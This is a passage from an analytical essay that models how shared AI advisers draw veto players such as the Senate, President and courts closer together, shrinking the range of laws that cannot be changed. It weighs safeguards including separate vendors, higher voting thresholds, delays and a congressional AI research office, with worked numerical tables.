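Now both consult a system that gives them the correct rate, and both believe it. The Senate goes back to 30 and the President to 70. With the status quo at 20, the winset shrinks from 40 points to 20, and the core grows from 40–60 to 30–70. Before the advice, they would have agreed to raise a law at 35, but now the Senate vetoes any increase to it and the President vetoes any cut.

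The shared belief can have this effect even if it is false. If it moves everyone's preferred policy by the same amount, the Senate and the President are 40 points apart whatever the belief is. The belief does affect where the core lies.

| What both believe | Senate wants | President wants | Winset from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their old, separate estimates | 40 | 60 | 20 to 60 |
| The true accident rate | 30 | 70 | 20 to 40 |
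| The Senate's old, high estimate | 40 | 80 | 20 to 60 |
| The President's old, low estimate | 20 | 60 | nothing |

If both adopt the Senate's estimate, the winset of a law at 20 stays the same, but they can no longer agree to change a law at 70 that both would once have relaxed. If both adopt the President's estimate, the Senate is satisfied with the law at 20 and rejects any change.

Shared facts draw officeholders together when their mistakes exaggerate their differences. Suppose the Senate's goals point to 40 and the President's to 60, but the Senate underestimates the accident rate and wants 30, while the President overestimates it and wants 70. With correct information they want 40 and 60, which doubles the winset of a status quo at 20.

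This second case is probably more common in politics, where people tend to believe facts that support their side. Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit that view, since information from the chatbot brought people together far more often than it drove them apart. But we can't tell from officeholders' positions alone which case applies. A Senate at 40 and a President at 60 may have similar goals and accurate beliefs, or very different goals and opposite mistakes.

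To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to ask officeholders separately what they want and what they believe. Egorov and Sonin propose a similar test for AI systems, in which a researcher varies a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently to work out how much the advice responds to the facts. Their model also predicts that the political tilt does the most damage when a person's preferences and beliefs point in different directions, as the Senate's and the President's do when their mistakes hide their disagreement. If the system tilted its estimates enough to move each another five points toward what they would like to believe, the Senate would be at 25 and the President at 75. The winset would then run only from 20 to 30, a quarter of its length before either consulted the system.

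## Which safeguards keep vetoes separate?

When advice moves veto players' positions closer together, a safeguard has to keep some distance between those positions or change the rules under which the players agree. The model can be used to test each proposed safeguard by working out which existing laws would remain impossible to change and which new ones could pass.

### Adding another reviewer

Suppose a court with an ideal point of 80 gains the power of constitutional review. Without AI, the court widens the locked range from 30–70 to 30–80. If the law is at 75, for example, the President, the House and the Senate would all accept a cut to 66, but the court would block it.

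Suppose all four consult an adviser at 50 and give it a weight of 0.8. This puts the President at 54, the House at 52 and the Senate at 46, and moves the court from 80 to 56. The court then widens the locked range only from 46–54 to 46–56, and it would let the others cut the law at 75 to anything above 37.

In general, a reviewer who starts some distance outside the others' core adds that distance multiplied by (1 − w). A reviewer who starts inside the core adds nothing, because the other players absorb that reviewer both before and after the advice.

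A court that does not consult the system stays at 80, so the locked range runs from 46 to 80, and the court adds 26 points to it instead of 10. A court at 60, which the others would absorb if nobody used AI, would raise the top of the locked range from 54 to 60. Whether the new reviewer uses the system can therefore matter more than where it starts. Judges may be good candidates, since few of the federal judges who answered the survey consult any one chatbot often.

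But the court at 80 protects only strict laws. If the law is at 35, the court wants an increase, like everyone else. Protecting lax laws would require a second independent reviewer near the low end of the scale.

### A different adviser for one branch

Another remedy is to give the branches different systems. In the next table, the President and the House still use the adviser at 50, the Senate uses its own, and everyone gives the advice a weight of 0.8.

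| Senate's adviser | Senate moves to | Winset from 20 | Locked range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (shared) | 46 | 20 to 72 | 46 to 54 |
| 45 | 42 | 20 to 64 | 42 to 54 |
| 40 | 38 | 20 to 56 | 38 to 54 |
| 30 | 30 | 20 to 40 | 30 to 54 |
| 20 | 22 | 20 to 24 | 22 to 54 |

With an adviser at 30, the winset extends to 40, as it did without AI, but only because the adviser shares the Senate's original position. With an adviser at 20, the winset almost disappears, so a partisan adviser can leave the branches more deadlocked than they would be without one.

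Giving only the Senate a separate system also leaves strict laws open to cuts. Without AI, the President would block any cut to a law at 65. With AI, the President is at 54, and all three would accept a cut to 44. Restoring the old locked range would require a separate adviser at 70 for the President too. The House could share either system, because it would stay between the Senate and the President.

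A government could not easily choose advisers in advance to keep vetoes separate, because the branches with the most extreme positions change from issue to issue. The Senate might want the loosest rules for industry and the strictest rules for immigration. An adviser that keeps the Senate's position apart from the President's on one issue might bring them together on the other.

### Do different vendors give different advice?

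In the table, each point of difference between the two advisers takes 1.6 points off the winset, so small differences barely shrink it. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 political role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Claude averaged 25, Gemini 28 and GPT 29. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied too much for that lean to be statistically significant.

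The regulation scale is half as long, so a gap of that size would put Claude and GPT about 2 points apart. If the Senate used one and the other branches used the other, the winset from 20 would extend to about 69 instead of 72. If the Senate used Grok, the winset would extend to about 43. These figures are only illustrative, because a general political lean is a poor guide to any particular rule. Still, Congress has approved the systems that resemble one another, but not Grok.

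*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the Swedish election study, found a similar pattern in writing tasks. It tested six models on 107 policy propositions, such as introducing an aviation tax, and collected 148,302 responses. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often, and Grok differed most, especially on migration, crime and gender. A legislature could therefore switch from an American to a Chinese or French supplier and get much the same slant.

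AI systems can also lean in the same direction while disagreeing on amounts. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok to divide a social budget for Spain and for Germany. Pensions take 40–45% of European social spending, but the four models gave them an average of 15% in Spain and 14% in Germany. They also gave housing about four times its real share.

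Yet Claude allocated 25.6% to Spanish pensions and GPT-4o allocated 7.9%. Branches using these two systems would still disagree about how much to cut, but both would be advised to cut pensions. If policy varies on only one dimension, that agreement is enough to make a new law possible. Some of the gap between the models' shares and the benchmark may come from the task, since the models also had to fund areas such as education and justice that the benchmark's social spending figures leave out.

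The evidence that the models really differ is stronger when they interpret a document than when they recommend a policy. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models to use the same detailed checklist to score how strongly AI policies addressed five goals, including national security, safety and civil rights. The models agreed on each policy's main goal but differed on the secondary ones. For the AI provisions of a US defence act, GPT-5.2 scored safety and security at 46 out of 100, and DeepSeek scored civil rights and antitrust at zero.

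Their article for federal agencies, *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), gives a clearer example. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all classed a Biden-era rule on exporting AI technology as a national security document. When given the checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity, compliance and audit requirements, but Grok still treated the rule mainly as an export control.

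These differences could preserve a veto that could not be predicted from the players' positions alone. The absorption rule can fail when players weigh the issues differently, as in the earlier example of a court that cared only about the enforcement budget. An adviser could have the same effect by drawing a branch's attention to one part of every bill. It could also remove a veto, if a branch never noticed an audit requirement it would have objected to.

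Carvão and colleagues used one prompt, chosen to imitate an ordinary analyst, and did not test how other wordings would change the scores. They warn that an update could narrow or widen the differences. They advise agencies to record which model and version they used and how they prompted it.

Separate suppliers may become a less useful safeguard as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. Policy questions rarely have one right answer, so these figures do not carry over directly, but they suggest that if the branches all buy the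 best systems available, their advisers will tend to miss the same things.

Researchers disagree about how similar different models' answers to open-ended questions are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported average similarities of 71–82% between different models' answers. In its best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and many other images each appeared much less often.

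They also showed that the original measure overstates similarity, because it counted between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas as convergent. Some excess similarity remained after they corrected for this. Their most useful result for a legislature is that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, since a new prompt costs far less than a second supplier.

### Using the same system differently

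Officeholders may rely less on an AI adviser's answers if they ask better questions. When they share an adviser, they can easily mistake similar conclusions for consensus. Helming and Marsh's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* includes guidelines for politicians and officials, under which similar conclusions reached by several people who have used chatbots should be treated as "shared influence".

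In one example, a transport official is drafting a brief on traffic congestion. Before opening a chatbot, the official lists the people affected and the trade-offs between their interests. The official then asks the chatbot the same question from each group's point of view and records what it changed, and a manager checks the record.

In the model, Helming and Marsh's procedure would lower the weight officials give the chatbot's advice. If that weight fell from 0.8 to 0.5 in every branch, the locked range would grow from 8 points to 20, and the winset of a status quo at 20 would end at 60 instead of 72. Unlike a separate adviser for the Senate, the procedure protects strict and lax laws equally. Helming and Marsh do not report testing whether it makes officials rely on chatbots less, and busy offices may skip it.

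Officeholders could also consult several systems. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on tasks such as predicting a person's income. People made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When all the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

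Consulting a panel of AI systems helps each officeholder judge the advice, but it does little to keep the branches apart if they all consult the same panel. If three systems recommend positions of 48, 50 and 52 and every officeholder averages them, the effect is the same as one adviser recommending 50. A dissenting system would help more if it led officeholders to rely on their own judgment again.

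### Higher voting thresholds

A legislature could instead require more votes. In the earlier Senate, with 100 members spread evenly from 0 to 100, a 60-vote rule locks every law between 40 and 60. If every member moves a fraction w of the way toward an adviser at 50, keeping that range locked requires about 50 + 10/(1 − w) votes.

| Weight (w) | Votes needed to keep 40–60 locked |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
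| 0.25 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 100 |

If senators give their shared AI adviser's position a weight of 0.8, all of their own positions fall between 40 and 60, so only a unanimity rule would restore the old range. At any higher weight, no voting rule could restore it.

The existing 60-vote rule works much better if a large enough group of senators does not use the shared AI adviser. Suppose the 41 senators who want the loosest rules ignore it and the other 59 follow it. Stricter rules still need the vote of the senator about 40th from the loosest end, whose position has not changed, so the limit on how strict a replacement for a lax law can be stays the same. If only ten senators ignore the adviser, they cannot block anything under the 60-vote rule.

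A higher threshold also makes it harder to reverse a change in the law that resulted from an adviser's error. This is Stephenson's objection to treating vetoes as a source of moderation.

### Delays and expiry dates

A compulsory delay doesn't change what the veto players want, so it doesn't protect against gradual convergence. If all three branches have spent years moving toward 50, a six-month delay won't change their votes.

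Delay protects against short-lived changes in advice, such as the earlier update from 50 to 65 that allowed a law at 50 to be changed. With a second vote several months later, the Senate would reject the bill if the developer had restored the old version by then, but otherwise the bill would still pass. A waiting period is therefore useful only if it is long enough for someone to notice the change, and officials are more likely to notice if they record which version they used.

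An expiry date would deal with laws that outlast the advice behind them, like the one in the earlier example that stayed at 64 after everyone stopped using the system. When the law lapsed, policy would return to 50, and the Senate, back at 30, would refuse to renew the higher figure. However, expiry also lets any veto player who prefers the old policy block renewal, even when the new law works well.

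### What legal scholars propose

Legal scholars have mostly worried about a different problem, that AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts. Lawfare's research agenda *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* argues that AI agents could act so quickly and in such close coordination that courts would have no time to stop an unlawful action. A court that can only award damages afterwards has lost its veto, even if its views are independent. Delay would be valuable here, and one of the agenda's questions is when the friction that human decision-makers create is essential to liberty.

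The agenda also suggests building up AI capacity in Congress and especially in the courts so that they can keep pace. One of its questions is whether AI could help Congress quickly negotiate laws with bipartisan support. That would make Congress a stronger check on the President, but it might also remove a check within Congress by bringing the two parties' positions together.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) makes the most concrete proposal. Congress would ban the executive from using AI in sensitive areas, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, unless Congress had approved the specific system by law. At present, if the President deploys a system that Congress dislikes, Congress would normally need two-thirds of both houses to stop it over a veto. Under the proposal, either house could block a system by refusing to approve it.

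The approval would mean less if both houses and the President asked the same chatbot whether the system was safe. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, controlled by Congress alone, because he thinks it unwise for Congress to depend on executive-branch bodies for information. The office would have separate majority and minority staff, plus some shared nonpartisan staff, so each party would have advisers it trusts. It would still rely heavily on tests run by outsiders and the executive, so it would be independent mainly in how it interpreted the results.

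O'Keefe acknowledges that Congress is already gridlocked and that the approval requirement could cripple the government's ability to act. The model supports this concern, because advice that pulled the two halves of the earlier Senate apart doubled the range of locked laws, and partisan staff could have a similar effect.

A more modest separation may come sooner. In March 2026 the Library of Congress asked for an extra $5.4 million to build its own AI platform, partly to analyse legislative data for the Congressional Research Service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Because the service advises both chambers, the platform could separate Congress from the executive without separating the House from the Senate. In the running example, if the platform's point is 50 and the President's own adviser is at 70, the locked range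 widens from 46–54 to 46–70, but the winset from 20 still ends at 72 because the Senate sets that limit.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that when a decision involves a major trade-off between values, AI should clarify the choice and leave people to make it. Otherwise, it argues, officials risk "values laundering", in which a moral choice passes for a neutral calculation. Such an adviser would have no policy position of its own, though its choice of which trade-offs to describe could still influence officeholders.

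### The case for one adviser

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that using one algorithm throughout a field is less harmful than its critics suppose. They mainly discuss hiring, where a common objection is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the people it ranks low will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same, so the same number of people end up without one.

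This reply doesn't carry over to legislation. There is no fixed number of laws to pass, and a bill needs every veto player's approval, whereas a job applicant needs only one employer's. Agreement among employers changes who gets hired, while agreement among veto players changes how much policy can move. Hedden and Raghavan note that their argument is weaker where nothing limits the total, as with film awards, which could all go to the same actor.

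Their argument about accuracy applies better. Several independent algorithms hold more information than one, but a single algorithm that pools all their information can do better still. In their hiring simulations, the pooled algorithm chose the best candidates, separate algorithms came close behind, and one ordinary shared algorithm came last. If three systems estimate how many accidents a rule would prevent, and each is typically wrong by 6 points, averaging their estimates cuts the error to about 3.5 points if their mistakes are independent, but only to about 5.1 points if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.6.

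For factual questions, a good shared adviser that draws on several systems could serve the branches better than three rival ones. It would also be easier to check for bias than hundreds of private chatbot accounts. Hedden and Raghavan argue that competition should limit the damage from a poor shared algorithm, because a firm gains by finding good candidates that others overlooked. An opposition party has a similar reason to look for mistakes in advice the government follows, though it gains less if its own staff trust the same system.

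The objection they find most compelling is that a shared algorithm explores too little. If an option does badly in its first few trials, everyone who sees the same results abandons it, while separate groups might give it another chance. They prove that, given enough time, separate groups are more likely to identify the better of two options. Their proof assumes that everyone can choose freely, which fits American states better than branches that must agree on one law. If the states all took the same advice, fewer of them might try the policy that turned out to work.

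Ending a deadlock can also be the right result. Suppose the accident rate has risen sharply since the branches set the rule at 35, and the Senate has not noticed. Reliable information moves the Senate from 30 to 45, and the branches raise the rule. A separate adviser that kept the Senate at 30 would block the increase, and so would a higher threshold if the Senate's pivotal member stayed below 35. Someone who wants the rule to stay at 35 would consider either safeguard a success.
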